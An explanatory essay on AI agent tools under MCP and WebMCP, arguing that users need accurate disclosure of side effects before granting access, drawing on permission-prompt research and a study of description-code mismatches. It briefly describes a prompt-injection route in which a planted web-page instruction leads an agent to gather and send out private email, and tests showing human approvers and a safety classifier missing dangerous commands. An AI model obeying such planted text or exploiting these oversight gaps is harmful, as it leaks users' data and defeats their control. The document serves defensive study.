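# Telling users what an AI agent's tools will do before they grant access

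## What a user approves when an AI agent is given a tool

An AI agent is a language model that can use software tools to act as well as write. A tool is a named operation that the model can call, such as "share folder" or "submit order". Each tool comes with a tool description, which consists of its name, a schema listing the inputs it accepts, and a short text about what it does. The model always receives this description, while the user sees it only sometimes, usually when deciding whether to let the agent have the tool. That decision, called the grant, covers everything the tool's code does, including anything the description omits.

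### One tool from publication to execution

Google Chrome Labs' *WebMCP*, a demonstration of a browser interface of the same name, includes a simple booking tool. A web page with a booking widget acts as the server, the program or page that offers tools. The page publishes the tool under the name `bookSlot`, with the description "Reserve a 30-minute consultation." The tool's schema requires a date, a time, a name and an email address. The developer has also attached a one-line function that passes these values to a booking system.

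The client is the application that connects the model to tools and shows the user permission prompts. Here it is the browser or a browser extension. It collects the tool's name, description and schema and passes them to the model along with the page's address and title. The function itself stays on the page.

Suppose the user has allowed the agent to use the site and types "Book me Tuesday at 2pm". The model compares the request with the tool descriptions it has received, picks `bookSlot`, and writes a call with the tool's name, the date, the time, and the user's name and email address. The client forwards the call, and the page's function runs and returns a result to the model, which reports that the booking has gone through.

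The effects the user cares about happen inside the booking system. The system might only mark the slot as taken, or it might also email the consultant, charge a deposit to a saved card, or add the user's address to a mailing list. The demonstration does not show what happens inside the system, and on a live site neither the model nor the user would have any more information.

A tool's code runs with the user's authority. According to the unofficial community guide *WebMCP*, the browser runs the page's function in the page's own context, with the user's session and state. The site treats an agent working for a signed-in customer as that customer. The tool's description doesn't limit what the function can do. If the session allows charges to a saved card, the function can make one even if the description doesn't mention cards.

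### MCP and WebMCP

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting AI applications with outside systems. An application's client asks a server for its tools, receives a list of their descriptions, and later sends calls. Anthropic introduced MCP in 2024, according to Granados (2026) in *MCP 2026 changes the rules*; before that, a model could suggest a list of steps, but the user had to carry them out one by one. The current revision is dated 28 July 2026. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) counts it as the fifth release and puts monthly downloads of MCP's software development kits above 400 million, four times the figure at the start of the year. In this revision, each request travels on its own, with no lasting session between client and server (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The protocol still has no built-in way to check a description against the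 code behind it, a gap that Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) set out to measure in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*.

WebMCP applies the same idea inside the browser. A page registers its own JavaScript functions as tools, and an agent calls them instead of working out which button to press. The draft specification, the Web Machine Learning Community Group's *WebMCP*, compares such a page to an MCP server whose tools run in the page. The group belongs to W3C, the web's main standards body, but the draft is neither a W3C Standard nor on the track to become one. According to W3C's *WebML CG Teleconference* (2026), W3C's architecture, privacy and security groups were reviewing the draft on 20 August, but none had officially responded. Chrome for Developers (2026) offers WebMCP from Chrome 149 as an origin trial, which lets a site sign up to use the unfinished feature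 with its ordinary visitors. Chromium's *Intent to Experiment* (2026) schedules the trial to version 156 on WebView, the component that shows web pages inside Android apps, with a full release there tentatively planned for 157. The support table in the *WebMCP* guide, checked on 5 November 2026, also lists an Edge trial and support in ChatGPT's desktop app, and shows the positions of Firefox and Safari as still under discussion.

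A user normally has to add an MCP server to an application, which gives them a chance to ask what it does before consenting to its use. WebMCP tools come with the web page, so the user doesn't have to add them.

### Local and global effects

A side effect is anything a tool call changes, sends, spends or triggers, apart from the result it returns. When someone orders a taxi through an app, the result is a confirmation, and the side effects are that a car is sent and a card is charged. A tool that adds two numbers doesn't need to have any side effects.

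A local effect is a side effect confined to the object named in the call. For example, renaming a photo changes only that photo. A global effect extends beyond that object to other people, other systems or the whole account. Changing a password on a phone may sign the user out on all their other devices.

A single tool call can have both the effect its description names and effects it omits, so a description can mislead without being false. For example, a calendar tool described as "Delete an event" removes the event from the user's calendar, but if the event has twelve guests, the calendar service may also send them cancellation notices and release the meeting room. A user could reasonably assume the tool affects only their own calendar and approve the call without expecting the guests to be told that the meeting is off.

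The cancellation notices are an undeclared side effect, meaning one that the tool description does not mention. The weather tool is an even plainer case, because most people would assume that asking about the weather changes nothing. *Tools* (2026), part of the Model Context Protocol specification, includes a sample tool with the description "Get current weather information for a location". Shi and colleagues open their study with a weather tool whose code fetches the forecast, but also saves the city in a usage history, updates the user's profile, and reports the query to an analytics service. The specification's description would fit this tool as well as it would fit one that only fetched the forecast. Another of their examples is a tool described as "Search local files by name". Its code first changes the permissions on the search folder so that any user of the machine can read and alter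 it, then completes the search and leaves the new permissions in place.

A tool's description can fail to match its code even when no attacker is involved. Shi and colleagues point out that the weather tool's developer may see the extra steps as harmless groundwork for better recommendations, and that mismatches also arise when code changes and nobody updates the description. They found mismatches in 9.93% of the tools they examined, counting all kinds, including tools that do less than described.

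Their formal definition is useful here. On the side of effects, a description is consistent with its code when every effect the code produces belongs to the set of effects the description discloses:

Ψ(actual) ⊆ Ψ(claimed)

A description fails the test only if it omits an effect of the code. A developer could therefore pass by listing everything that might conceivably happen, which wouldn't help a user decide whether to grant access. The definition also treats all effects alike, whatever their reach. A tool that edits the one file the user named and a tool that gives strangers access to a whole folder both change stored state. We separate local from global effects because the user would want to hear about the second tool's effect first.

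### Where a person may be asked

A person may face a decision at four points before a tool's code runs: choosing from a catalogue, connecting a server, granting a permission, and approving one call. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) does not specify which of these a client must use. Its specification recommends that a human always be able to deny a call and that applications make clear which tools the model can reach. These are "should" clauses, though, and the specification leaves the design of the interaction to whoever builds the client.

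**Choosing from a catalogue.** A catalogue is a directory, registry or store where users or agents find tools. One example is Claude's connectors directory, to which developers submit MCP servers. A user choosing from a catalogue has the text of the entry and whatever the catalogue adds about the publisher. The user may not have a task in mind yet, and has no tool-call arguments to inspect. WebMCP tools can skip this stage. Chrome for Developers lists as a limitation that a browser has to visit a site to find out whether it has any tools.

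**Connecting a server.** The client can now fetch the actual list of tools, so the user could in principle read every description before going further. But a server may check the authorization sent with the request and return only the tools permitted by the scopes the user has granted (the parts of an account opened to the application). Some users will therefore have signed in and agreed to the scopes before anyone can show them the full list of tools they have made available. The list can also change later. A server that supports change notices should then send one to clients that have subscribed to them, but whether the user is told depends on the client.

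Users often approve something larger than a single tool. In ChatGPT's desktop app, they approve websites. According to OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app*, ChatGPT asks before using a new site unless the user has already allowed it or chosen a more permissive setting. A user can select an arrow in the address bar to see which tools the page provides and whether they read information or make changes, then select a tool to learn what it does, according to OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app*. But ChatGPT can automatically find and use a tool that matches the request, so a user can approve the site and get the task done without reading the tool's description.

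**Approving a single call** is the only stage at which the arguments exist. The MCP specification recommends that clients show them to the user before sending them to the server, to prevent accidental or malicious leaks of private data. Many clients ask for this approval only for more consequential actions. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Adds WebMCP Site Tools To ChatGPT’s Browser* reports that OpenAI has ChatGPT confirm purchases, deletions, changes to account settings, messages, and the sharing of personal information. Such a rule depends on the client recognising the actions it covers. If a tool that deletes an event also sends twelve messages, and its description doesn't mention them, the client may ask about the deletion without telling the user about the messages.

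Later prompts can tell the user more about their own request, but not about what the tool will do with it. For `bookSlot`, the final prompt could show the day, the hour and the email address the browser is about to send. Its only description of what the booking system will do with them would still be the one the page published at the start, "Reserve a 30-minute consultation." Asking more often does not fix this, because each new prompt uses the same description.

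One partial exception is that the code can stop and ask the user for input. An MCP server may answer a call with a request for further input, and the WebMCP draft includes a function that lets a page ask for the user's input while a tool is running. The developer who writes such a question knows what the code is about to do, so the question can be a good one. But it comes very late, and only if the developer thought to include it. The WebMCP security guidance from Chrome for Developers (2026) describes the wider question of how to manage consent across the different parties as still under discussion.

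### One description, two readers

The MCP specification defines a tool's description field as a "human-readable description of functionality". It also describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can discover and call them on its own. The same few lines must therefore help the model select tools and help a person decide whether to consent to them. A tool definition may also include a display title, icons and machine-readable hints about the tool's behaviour, but it has no separate field for explaining the tool to the user.

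The model and the user need different information from a tool's description. The model has to distinguish the tool from similar ones and fill in the arguments correctly. "Reserve a 30-minute consultation" is probably enough for that, since the schema supplies the rest. The user wants to know whether the booking costs anything, whether they can cancel, and who receives their email address. Developers quickly notice when a description is inadequate for the model, because it picks the wrong tool or sends a malformed date. But the call still succeeds when the description omits what the user needs to know, so the developer may not learn of the problem until someone complains. I expect ordinary testing alone to produce descriptions that work very well for models but not necessarily for users.

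Space is also limited. Chrome for Developers advises keeping a tool description to 500 characters to avoid running into agents' own guardrails. That is about eighty words for both the agent and the user. If a developer uses them all to explain when to select the tool and how to format its inputs, there is no room to mention the twelve guests.

A single sentence in a tool's description can sometimes inform both the model and the user. The MCP specification suggests that a tool that creates a shopping basket should state how long baskets last, so that the model can consider this before creating one. A shopper would want to know this too. According to Search Engine Journal's *WebMCP Connects AI Agents To Actions Inside Websites*, Shopify's `proceed_to_checkout` tool takes the shopper to the checkout without completing the purchase. If the tool's description includes this, both the model and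 the shopper can tell that the order is unfinished and no payment has been made.

The shop may not have written the tool's description. Shopify provides ten WebMCP tools on every storefront built with Liquid, its template language, and chose their initial actions and descriptions. Cloudflare has previewed a way to add WebMCP at the network edge without changing the site's code. A shopper who grants access because they trust a merchant may be relying on a description that a platform wrote without knowing what that merchant's systems do when a cart changes or an order comes in.

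## Why the person approving must be able to understand the tool

Suppose a user grants an agent the "Delete an event" tool, and the agent uses it to cancel a meeting with twelve guests. The tool also sends the guests cancellation notices, as it was written to do. The user clicked "Allow", but the case for disclosing side effects before a grant starts from the view that the user agreed only to the deletion.

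### The argument from consent

Approval authorises only what the person could have foreseen. People already apply this rule to one another. Someone who gives a plumber a key so that he can fix a tap has agreed to him turning off the water, and probably to some mess, but not to him copying the key for a colleague, even though handing it over made that possible.

An approval counts if the user could have understood what the tool would do, even if they didn't. A contract usually binds a person who signs it without reading it, because they had the chance to read it. Clicking "Allow" can work the same way if the description included the effect before the user decided, in words that this user could understand. When the description leaves out the guests, even the most careful reader has no such chance. If approvals counted only when the user had actually understood, developers couldn't rely on any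 of them, since nobody can check what a user understood.

The person who approves a tool also bears the consequences. The tool runs in their session, so the notices go out in their name and any charge goes on their card. Actually understanding the tool therefore matters more here than having had a fair chance to read about it. If the user ignored that chance, they may be the one who has to apologise to the guests, but the guests still get the notices, which only someone who understood the tool could have stopped. The guests are affected too, though nobody asked them. The user can't consent for them, but is the only person at the prompt who knows them.

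The model usually can't fill in what a tool's description leaves out, because it can't inspect the code. A coding agent may be able to read the source files of a server running on the user's own machine, but not those of a remote server. A capable model might guess that a calendar tool notifies guests, since most calendar services do, and tell the user. But such guesses fail for tools that behave unusually, which are the ones the user most needs to hear about. However attentive the user is, the information has to be available somewhere outside the server, where a person or a model could find it.

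Finally, a grant covers later calls that the user may never see. WorkOS's *Step-up authentication for AI agents* (2026) describes the usual arrangement: the agent receives an access token that lasts an hour and a means of renewing it for much longer. Every later call arrives with the same credential and the same level of trust, whether it reads a record or deletes a whole environment. WorkOS sells login software, so it has an interest in the problem, but the mechanism is standard. A user approving a single call can check its arguments, but a user granting access has to foresee a whole class of calls. The grant is still valid if the user could have understood it, but if they won't be asked again, their protection depends on what they did understand at the start.

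A standing permission can allow far more than its wording suggests. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, users can write rules that let certain shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 49.5% of active command-line users had written one by June 2026. About 5% allow any command outright, and another 43% have rules that allow an interpreter such as Python, which Anthropic regards as practically the same. A Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere, so a rule that allows Python permits nearly everything the user might have wanted to be asked about, even though it looks narrow.

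A post on the Model Context Protocol blog points out that the risk of a tool that searches email depends on what else the agent can do in the same session. If the agent can also read web pages written by strangers and send data out, an instruction planted on a page could lead it to collect private messages and pass them on. The person approving needs to understand each tool to foresee what the agent may do with it, but might still not foresee what the agent could do with several tools together.

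### What the MCP specification requires

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification contains much of this argument, though mostly in non-binding wording. The table lists the relevant clauses from the overview drafted for the July 2026 revision and from that revision's page on tools. A "host" is the AI application that contains the client.

| Wording | Force |
|---|---|
| "Users must explicitly consent to and understand all data access and operations" | Principle, in lower case |
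| "Hosts must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool" | Principle, in lower case |
| "Users should understand what each tool does before authorizing its use" | Principle, in lower case |
| Implementors SHOULD build robust consent and authorization flows | Formal recommendation |
| A human SHOULD always be able to deny a tool call | Formal recommendation |
| Clients MUST treat tool annotations as untrusted unless the server is trusted | Binding |

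In the overview, words like "must" have their formal meaning "when, and only when, they appear in all capitals", so a lowercase "must" is not a formal requirement. The overview also states that the protocol cannot enforce its principles. The binding clause, from the Model Context Protocol page on tools, requires clients to distrust a server's machine-readable hints but doesn't require the server to write complete ones. Under these clauses, a client could conform to the protocol even if its users understood nothing about the tools they had approved.

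The sentence about consent and understanding dates from the first version, Model Context Protocol (2024). The November 2025 revision contains all three lower-case principles. The next revision is due on 30 March 2027, according to the project's roadmap (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

The principle that users "must" understand a tool is best read as requiring the host to give them the means to understand it. A host can show the user an accurate account in good time, but it cannot make them take it in. Whoever wrote the tool must in turn supply the information for that account, because the host usually has no information about the tool's effects beyond what the server has disclosed.

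### Yee's principles for secure interaction

The idea is older than AI agents. Yee (2002), *User Interaction Design for Secure Systems*, sets out ten principles for designing secure software. Weinhold (2007), a set of slides on the paper with the same title, summarises its starting point, which is that security depends as much on correct use of the software as on correct code, though people tend to treat security problems as programming errors. The slides also quote Garfinkel and Spafford's definition of a secure computer as one its owner can depend on to "behave as you expect". By that standard, the calendar tool is insecure even if its code has no bugs. The developer can fix this by changing what the tool does or by writing a better description, which changes what the user expects.

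Yee's principle of clarity comes closest to the present argument. According to H-BRS's *Clarity*, part of a collection of design principles kept by Bonn-Rhein-Sieg University, users should be able to see the consequences of any action that affects security before they take it. The information they need for a good decision should be accurate and available beforehand, since afterwards may be too late. The collection also calls the principle "Foresight", which is the better name for tools. "Reserve a 30-minute consultation" is a clear sentence, but a user reading it couldn't foresee having to pay a deposit.

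Visibility is a separate principle from clarity, which helps users at the moment they grant access. As H-BRS's *Visibility* (2016) paraphrases the visibility principle, the system should clearly indicate whether security is being applied, with status indicators to remind people who have forgotten to turn on a safeguard. For an agent, this would mean users can see at any time which permissions are still in force, even if they granted them a month ago and have since forgotten.

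### Whether people read permission prompts

All of this assumes that somebody reads the text. If nobody does, an accurate description might only protect the developer from blame.

The classic evidence comes from Android phones. In 2011, the last page users saw before installing an app listed the permissions the app requested, and they could accept them all or cancel. In *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt, Ha and colleagues tested whether the list worked. They surveyed 308 Android users in the United States and Canada, recruited through in-app ads. They also watched 25 people in the San Francisco Bay Area choose and install a coupon app on their own phones. To avoid making these participants unusually cautious, the researchers introduced themselves as computer science students and didn't reveal until the end that they studied security.

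Few people checked permissions when installing an app. In the survey, 17.5% said they had done so the last time they installed one. In the laboratory, 4 of the 24 people counted (17%) looked at the permissions list, ten knew it existed but ignored it, and ten had never noticed it. The laboratory sample is small, with a 95% confidence interval of 5% to 37%, but the two methods produced similar results and have different weaknesses.

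Understanding was also poor. Of 302 survey respondents who answered three multiple-choice questions about what permissions allow, eight (2.6%) got all three right. To be marked right, an answer had to include every correct option and no wrong ones. About half of the answers included at least one correct option, but the average score was 21%.

In a less famous part of the study that bears more directly on tool descriptions, Felt and colleagues had the laboratory participants open the permissions of an app they already used, read each one aloud and explain it. The average score was 39%, and a quarter of the time participants couldn't explain the permission at all. They had just read the words aloud, so inattention can't explain these results. When participants were then asked whether the app could send text messages without their knowledge, only 9 of the 25 answered correctly, no better than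 guessing. Four people had chosen apps that could, and three of those four said theirs couldn't. A few minutes earlier, one of the three had asked what the permission meant and had correctly repeated the explanation.

Much of the fault lay in the wording of the permissions. Android put the permission to place phone calls under the large heading "Services that cost you money", and almost as many people thought it let an app charge their credit card as knew it let the app make calls. Other entries named a resource, such as "full Internet access", and left users to work out the possible consequences. Felt and colleagues recommended describing risks instead. Many users hadn't read the warnings, but many also couldn't have understood them if they had. The study shows that getting people to look at a bad description achieves little, but it didn't test rewritten warnings, so it doesn't show how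 much better wording would have helped.

People pay less attention to permission requests when they see them often. Of the ten laboratory participants who knew about the list but ignored it, three volunteered that they used to read it and had stopped. One woman gradually stopped worrying about apps requesting her location because so many did. Android showed permission warnings for about 90% of apps at the time. Felt and colleagues also cite several earlier studies in which people clicked through security dialogs that interrupted a task. Android's designers had put the list at installation partly to avoid this habit, but most users dismissed it there too.

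### What approval rates show

Coding agents ask for permission far more often than app stores did. Anthropic's engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who keep clicking "approve" stop paying close attention to what they are approving. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* cites Anthropic's figure that users approve 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and concludes that the human in the loop was not a meaningful control. By August 2026, Anthropic's figure had risen to 97%.

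These numbers alone don't establish that conclusion. If three of a hundred prompts are dangerous, a user who reads every prompt and refuses those three approves 97%, and so does a user who reads nothing and refuses three at random. Most commands in a coding session are routine, as Anthropic acknowledges, so we should expect a high approval rate from careful users as well as careless ones. The rate also doesn't measure whether the descriptions were adequate. If someone reads "Delete an event", thinks about it and clicks "Allow", that counts as an ordinary approval, even if the description left out what would happen to the guests.

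As evidence that users approve commands reflexively, Anthropic notes that the same people reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. But they may reject a plan because they'd prefer a different design rather than because they think it's dangerous. The comparison suggests that people engage more with a question about the work they asked for than with a single shell command, but it doesn't show how many of the approved commands they should have refused.

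Anthropic commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not for what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command appeared in one permission prompt. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Anthropic's automated classifier, a model that checks each action before it runs, blocked the same command in 937 cases (89.0%), including 800 in which the tester had let it through. The testers stopped six commands that the classifier missed, so combining the two would have raised the share caught to 89.6%.

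The refusal rate also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts. This is the clearest sign so far of habituation to an AI agent's prompts. However, Anthropic doesn't report whether it placed the dangerous command at random, so the testers who saw it late may have differed from those who saw it early.

There are two reasons to treat the 13.6% figure with caution. The testers worked in an artificial environment where a mistake couldn't damage anything of theirs, and people may take more care with their own files. Anthropic was also promoting a product that replaces these prompts. But even if real users caught three times as many dangerous commands, they would still miss more than half. Careful reading also can't reveal a tool's undeclared side effects, whereas the commands in this test were visibly dangerous.

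The objection therefore shows that a prompt people see dozens of times a day is a poor last line of defence, however well written. But it doesn't defeat the argument from consent, which requires only that the information be there for anyone who does read it. Felt and colleagues found that five of their 25 participants both knew about permissions and understood them reasonably well. Developers can't excuse a missing disclosure by pointing out that most people would have skipped it, because leaving it out makes careful users no better off than careless ones.

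### Sandboxes, administrators and reviewers

Some people go further and want to take the decision away from the user altogether. There are good reasons to do so in many settings, but someone still has to understand the tool, whatever the arrangement.

Developers of autonomous agents tend to see confirmations as friction and rely on sandboxes instead, according to the Model Context Protocol post. A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files, programs and network addresses the code can reach. Its protection doesn't depend on anyone's attention or honesty. A read-only sandbox would have stopped the file-search tool that quietly opened a folder to every user of the machine, whatever the tool's description said. The post recommends network controls or sandboxing, rather than hints from the server, wherever someone needs a guarantee that a tool can't leak data.

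Anthropic's engineers call sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability. That person has to know what the tool reads and writes, which addresses it contacts and which credentials it uses. If the developer doesn't disclose these, they must find them by trial and error, and the easy way to get a failing tool to work is to give it more access than it needs.

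A sandbox also can't contain effects at a service the tool is supposed to use. To delete the meeting, the calendar tool must be able to reach the calendar service, which then sends the notices from its own machines. No restriction on the user's computer can block the notices and still allow the deletion. The user therefore needs the same disclosure about such effects with a sandbox as without one.

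In many organisations, an administrator decides whether to grant access. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has an extension for this called Enterprise-Managed Authorization. According to the MCP blog, the organisation controls access to servers through its identity provider, the system that handles staff logins, and employees are connected without authorising each application themselves. The administrator can spend an afternoon examining and testing a server before approving it, while an employee would approve it in two seconds. An administrator can also set how often the agent asks for permission later. Garner Health, an Anthropic customer, used a central setting to make the classifier the default for all 550 employees.

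But when an administrator approves a tool centrally, an employee usually has to deal with the consequences, such as apologising to the guests, so both need some understanding of the tool. The administrator must understand its effects across the organisation, such as where data goes, what the tool can change in shared systems and what it can spend. The employee needs to know less, but must still know what the agent will do in their name to decide sensibly what to ask of it. For example, an employee who knows about the cancellation notices might tell the agent to wait until they've phoned the client.

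An administrator may also have to decide on behalf of a user who isn't there. The Model Context Protocol roadmap notes that the protocol's authorisation "assumes a person with a browser at consent time", while the caller is increasingly an agent working for an absent user, or one that has started other agents. A prompt at the moment of the call can't help an absent user, so whoever sets the agent's limits must understand the tool when they set them.

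The remaining alternative is for the user to delegate the review. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes a setting in which Claude makes permission decisions "on your behalf". Auto mode blocks actions that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment, and returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. On 22 October 2026 Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans the following week, which extends delegated review well beyond programmers.

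The results support delegation, at least for shell commands, but they also show how much an automated reviewer depends on the information it has. Apollo Research, a UK company that tests AI systems for safety, attacked the classifier with synthetic examples of harmful behaviour. Anthropic then strengthened it, mainly by giving it more context about the environment it was protecting, such as whether a code repository was public. Its miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. An upload can be routine or a leak depending on where it goes, so the classifier couldn't tell which it was without knowing the destination.

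A classifier processing the description "Delete an event" has a similar limitation. It can judge whether the user asked for the deletion, but if neither the description nor any other source mentions the notices, it has little basis for checking whether the user wanted them. Automated review therefore makes complete descriptions more valuable, because the classifier processes every one of them without fatigue.

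Human experts can do the same, either by reviewing catalogues or by warning others. In the Android study, 71% of survey respondents said they had looked at reviews before their last installation, about four times as many as had looked at permissions. Six of the 25 laboratory participants had learned about permissions from user reviews or news articles. Felt and colleagues suggested that a small group of knowledgeable users could protect the rest this way, but asked how those users would find out what an app actually did with its permissions. An expert who has only the developer's one-line description can explain it better than most people could, but can't add the effects it leaves out.

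Users who delegate approvals still need to understand which decisions remain theirs. Anthropic advises them to keep reviewing high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems a business runs on, because its classifier doesn't eliminate risk. Users can follow that advice only if the tool's description makes clear that a call will make such a change.

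## How tool descriptions understate consequences

Users, administrators and automated reviewers all rely on a tool's description, so it matters how often developers leave something out. In June 2026, Shi and colleagues compared descriptions with code for tools offered over the Model Context Protocol (MCP) and found a mismatch in about one in nine of the tools they could test. Their own accuracy check suggests that the true rate is closer to one in eight. Neither figure includes effects that never appear in the tool's code, such as the calendar service's cancellation notices.

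### Seven kinds of mismatch

Shi and colleagues count a tool as inconsistent if at least one of these conditions holds:

Φ(claimed) ≠ Φ(actual)

Ψ(actual) ⊈ Ψ(claimed)

Φ stands for the tool's functions, or the jobs it does for the user. The functions in the description must exactly match those in the code, so a developer can fail by listing a function the code lacks or by leaving one out. The second condition, where Ψ stands for effects, holds whenever the code has an undeclared side effect.

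Four subtypes concern functions and three concern effects. The paper illustrates them all with a tool for searching files.

| Subtype | Description | What the code does |
|---|---|---|
| Undeclared function | "Search local files by name" | Searches cloud storage as well |
| Overclaimed function | "Search local and cloud files by name" | Searches only local files |
| Misclaimed function | "Search local files by name" | Deletes the named file |
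| Ambiguous function | "Process local files" | Searches by name |
| State change | "Search local files by name" | Opens the folder to every user of the machine, then searches |
| Data leakage | "Search local files by name" | Searches, then uploads the search terms |
| Resource overconsumption | "Search local files by name" | Indexes the whole disk, then searches |

In the last three rows, the search gives the user the right files, and nothing in the result gives anyone a reason to look further.

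A state change lasts after the call has ended, until somebody happens to notice it and undo it.

Data leakage requires both sensitive data and a destination outside the user's environment. A search for a client's name or "divorce settlement" reveals a good deal to the recipient, even though search terms may sound harmless. The word "local" in the description also gives the user reason to think nothing leaves the machine.

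A detector needs a threshold for resource overconsumption, because every program uses some processor time. In practice, the detector's language model determines what is excessive. Indexing an entire disk to find one file is clearly excessive, though the user might notice only that the laptop has slowed down.

Functions and effects can be hard to tell apart. A tool that also searches cloud storage has an undeclared function, but it also has an undeclared effect, because it sends the search terms off the machine. A reviewer could reasonably count it as either, which limits what we can learn from the totals for each type.

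### How the detector compares text with code

Shi and colleagues' program, DCIChecker, first collects the code behind each tool. It recognises four of the ways Python developers can register a tool with a server. It starts from the function that runs when a model calls the tool and follows calls into the project's other functions, up to three levels deep. It separately lists sensitive operations, such as sending a network request, deleting a file or reading an environment variable, where developers often keep passwords and keys. It also keeps any fixed web address in the code, which helps to show where data might go.

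Three levels seem to be enough for the developer's own code, since only 4.7% of the calls that led further down went to more of that code. But 43.3% went to external libraries, which the program doesn't follow, so it can miss an effect inside a library.

A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then compares the collected code with the description. Models tend to go along with the way a question is worded, so DCIChecker prompts the model twice, once to judge whether the description and the code are consistent and once to judge whether they are inconsistent. Each answer includes any subtype and the model's reasons. If both answers carry the same label, DCIChecker accepts it. If they differ, even only in the subtype, DCIChecker uses a third prompt to give the model both sets of reasons and ask for a ruling. This prompt instructs the model to examine the code and the description for itself first,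 and to separate real violations from trivial ones.

The wording of the question made a large difference. Shi and colleagues tested each prompt on 400 real tools that they had labelled by hand, 197 of them as having descriptions inconsistent with their code. The prompt that asked about consistency caught only 93 of the 197, while the one that asked about inconsistency caught them all but raised 53 false alarms. The full procedure, which needed the third prompt for 153 of the 400 tools, caught 192 with eight false alarms. Anyone who pastes a tool into a chatbot and asks whether the description matches the code is likely to see a similar bias towards "yes".

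General security scanners are poor at finding mismatches between a tool's description and its behavior. Shi and colleagues made 280 artificial mismatches, 40 of each subtype, by having a model alter correct examples and a person choose the best results. Four existing scanners each caught between 8 and 69 of them, while DCIChecker caught 263. The scanners look for dangerous code and known attacks, so a clean scan is little evidence that a description is complete.

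### How many tools fail the comparison

The main dataset contained 19,200 tools from 2,214 servers written in Python, the most common language for MCP servers. Of these tools, 17,030 had a description that DCIChecker could test. It flagged 1,907, which is 11.2% of the testable tools and 9.93% of all tools. The flagged tools came from 775 servers, or 35% of the total.

The other 2,170 tools had no description text. They don't count as inconsistent, but a user deciding whether to grant access to one would have only its name and inputs to judge by. Together with the flagged tools, they make up 21% of the dataset.

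The 183 servers with three or more flagged tools were 8% of the total but accounted for 60% of the mismatches. On servers with several flagged tools, about two-thirds of those tools shared the server's most common subtype of mismatch. Shi and colleagues suggest that developers repeat habits and reuse templates. A reviewer who finds one bad description therefore has good reason to check the server's other tools.

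Three-quarters of the cases concerned functions. In the largest group, 35.4% of all cases, descriptions listed functions the code lacked. Undeclared side effects made up 24.8%, or about 470 tools.

That 24.8% is a minimum, because the study counts each case once, under its main subtype. If a tool uploads a file without telling the user but its main label concerns functions, it isn't counted in the 24.8%. Of the eight cases the paper describes in detail, six have an undeclared side effect, and five of those six also have a label for mismatched functions.

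The overall rate also needs correcting. Shi and colleagues hand-labelled a random selection of 200 tools that DCIChecker had flagged and 200 that it had passed. They found eight false alarms among the flagged tools and five misses among the passed tools. DCIChecker had therefore caught 192 of the 197 inconsistent tools in the sample, a recall of 97%.

But half the tools in that sample were flagged, while in the full dataset passed tools outnumber flagged ones by about eight to one. A small rate of misses among passed tools therefore adds up to many more tools in the full dataset. The calculation below, which Shi and colleagues don't report, applies the sample's error rates to the full dataset.

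| Detector's verdict | Tools in full dataset | Inconsistent in sample | Inconsistent in full dataset (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,907 | 192 of 200 (96%) | 1,831 |
| Passed | 15,123 | 5 of 200 (2.5%) | 378 |
| Total | 17,030 | | 2,209 |

About 2,200 inconsistent tools would be 13% of those tested. DCIChecker would have found 1,831 of them, which puts its recall near 83%.

The estimate assumes that each group of 200 was typical of the tools it came from, that the human labels were right, and that knowing the detector's verdict didn't sway the labelers. It also relies heavily on five misses in a group of 200, a rate with a 95% confidence interval of 0.8% to 5.7%. That range alone would allow about 1,950 to 2,700 inconsistent tools (11.5% to 16%) and a recall of 68% to 94%. The 13% estimate is therefore still rough, though better than 11.2%.

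### False assurances and unmentioned uploads

One of the eight detailed cases is a tool that submits orders to the MAX exchange. Its description includes the sentence "A confirmation prompt requires explicit user approval before execution." The code contains no such prompt. It sends the order straight to the exchange, so the user can stop it only if the client requests approval first.

*When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 90% of destructive tools in the official MCP registry have no server-side confirmation, so the missing prompt is not unusual. The harm comes from the description's false promise of one. A user who expects to check the price and quantity later may grant access more readily, and a model might submit a provisional order, expecting the user to correct it at the prompt. Both would probably have been more careful if the developer had written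 nothing about confirmation.

Another tool's description reads "Execute SQL queries safely on the salaries database." SQL is the standard language for reading and changing databases. The tool's code runs any SQL it receives without checking it, and makes any changes permanent. A user could take "safely" to mean that the tool only reads data, when it could change everyone's salary records.

The PDF converter's description reads "Convert local PDF file to Markdown using OCR" (software that recognises text in images), but the code uploads the file to an external service for conversion. Shi and colleagues take the description to mean that the conversion happens locally. The developer could reply that "local" describes the file, and the description is true on that reading. But a user who converted a medical letter would still have sent it to an outside company without knowing.

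The description of a similar tool does name the recipient: "Sends document to Unstructured and returns the text content." But it doesn't mention that the code also saves the extracted content in a new file on the user's computer. Shi and colleagues class this as resource overconsumption, because the files pile up with repeated use. On a shared computer, the user might care more about who else can open the files.

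Tool descriptions can omit effects that look like technical details. A tool that saves generated code to a file also changes the file's permissions so that every user of the machine can read and run it. Its description mentions only the saving, perhaps because the developer thought of the permission change as part of saving a program. Someone who wanted to inspect the code first might not have wanted it ready to run.

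### A second study, of whole servers

Four months earlier, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Don't believe everything you read*, had compared documentation with code on 10,240 MCP servers. Their program, MCPDiff, handles several programming languages. It finds the functions that no other function calls and traces everything they call. A language model summarises what each chain of calls does, as well as the server's README and manifest, which describe the project. MCPDiff converts the summaries into vectors, lists of numbers that are close together when texts have similar meanings, and uses them to work out how much of the code's behaviour the documentation covers.

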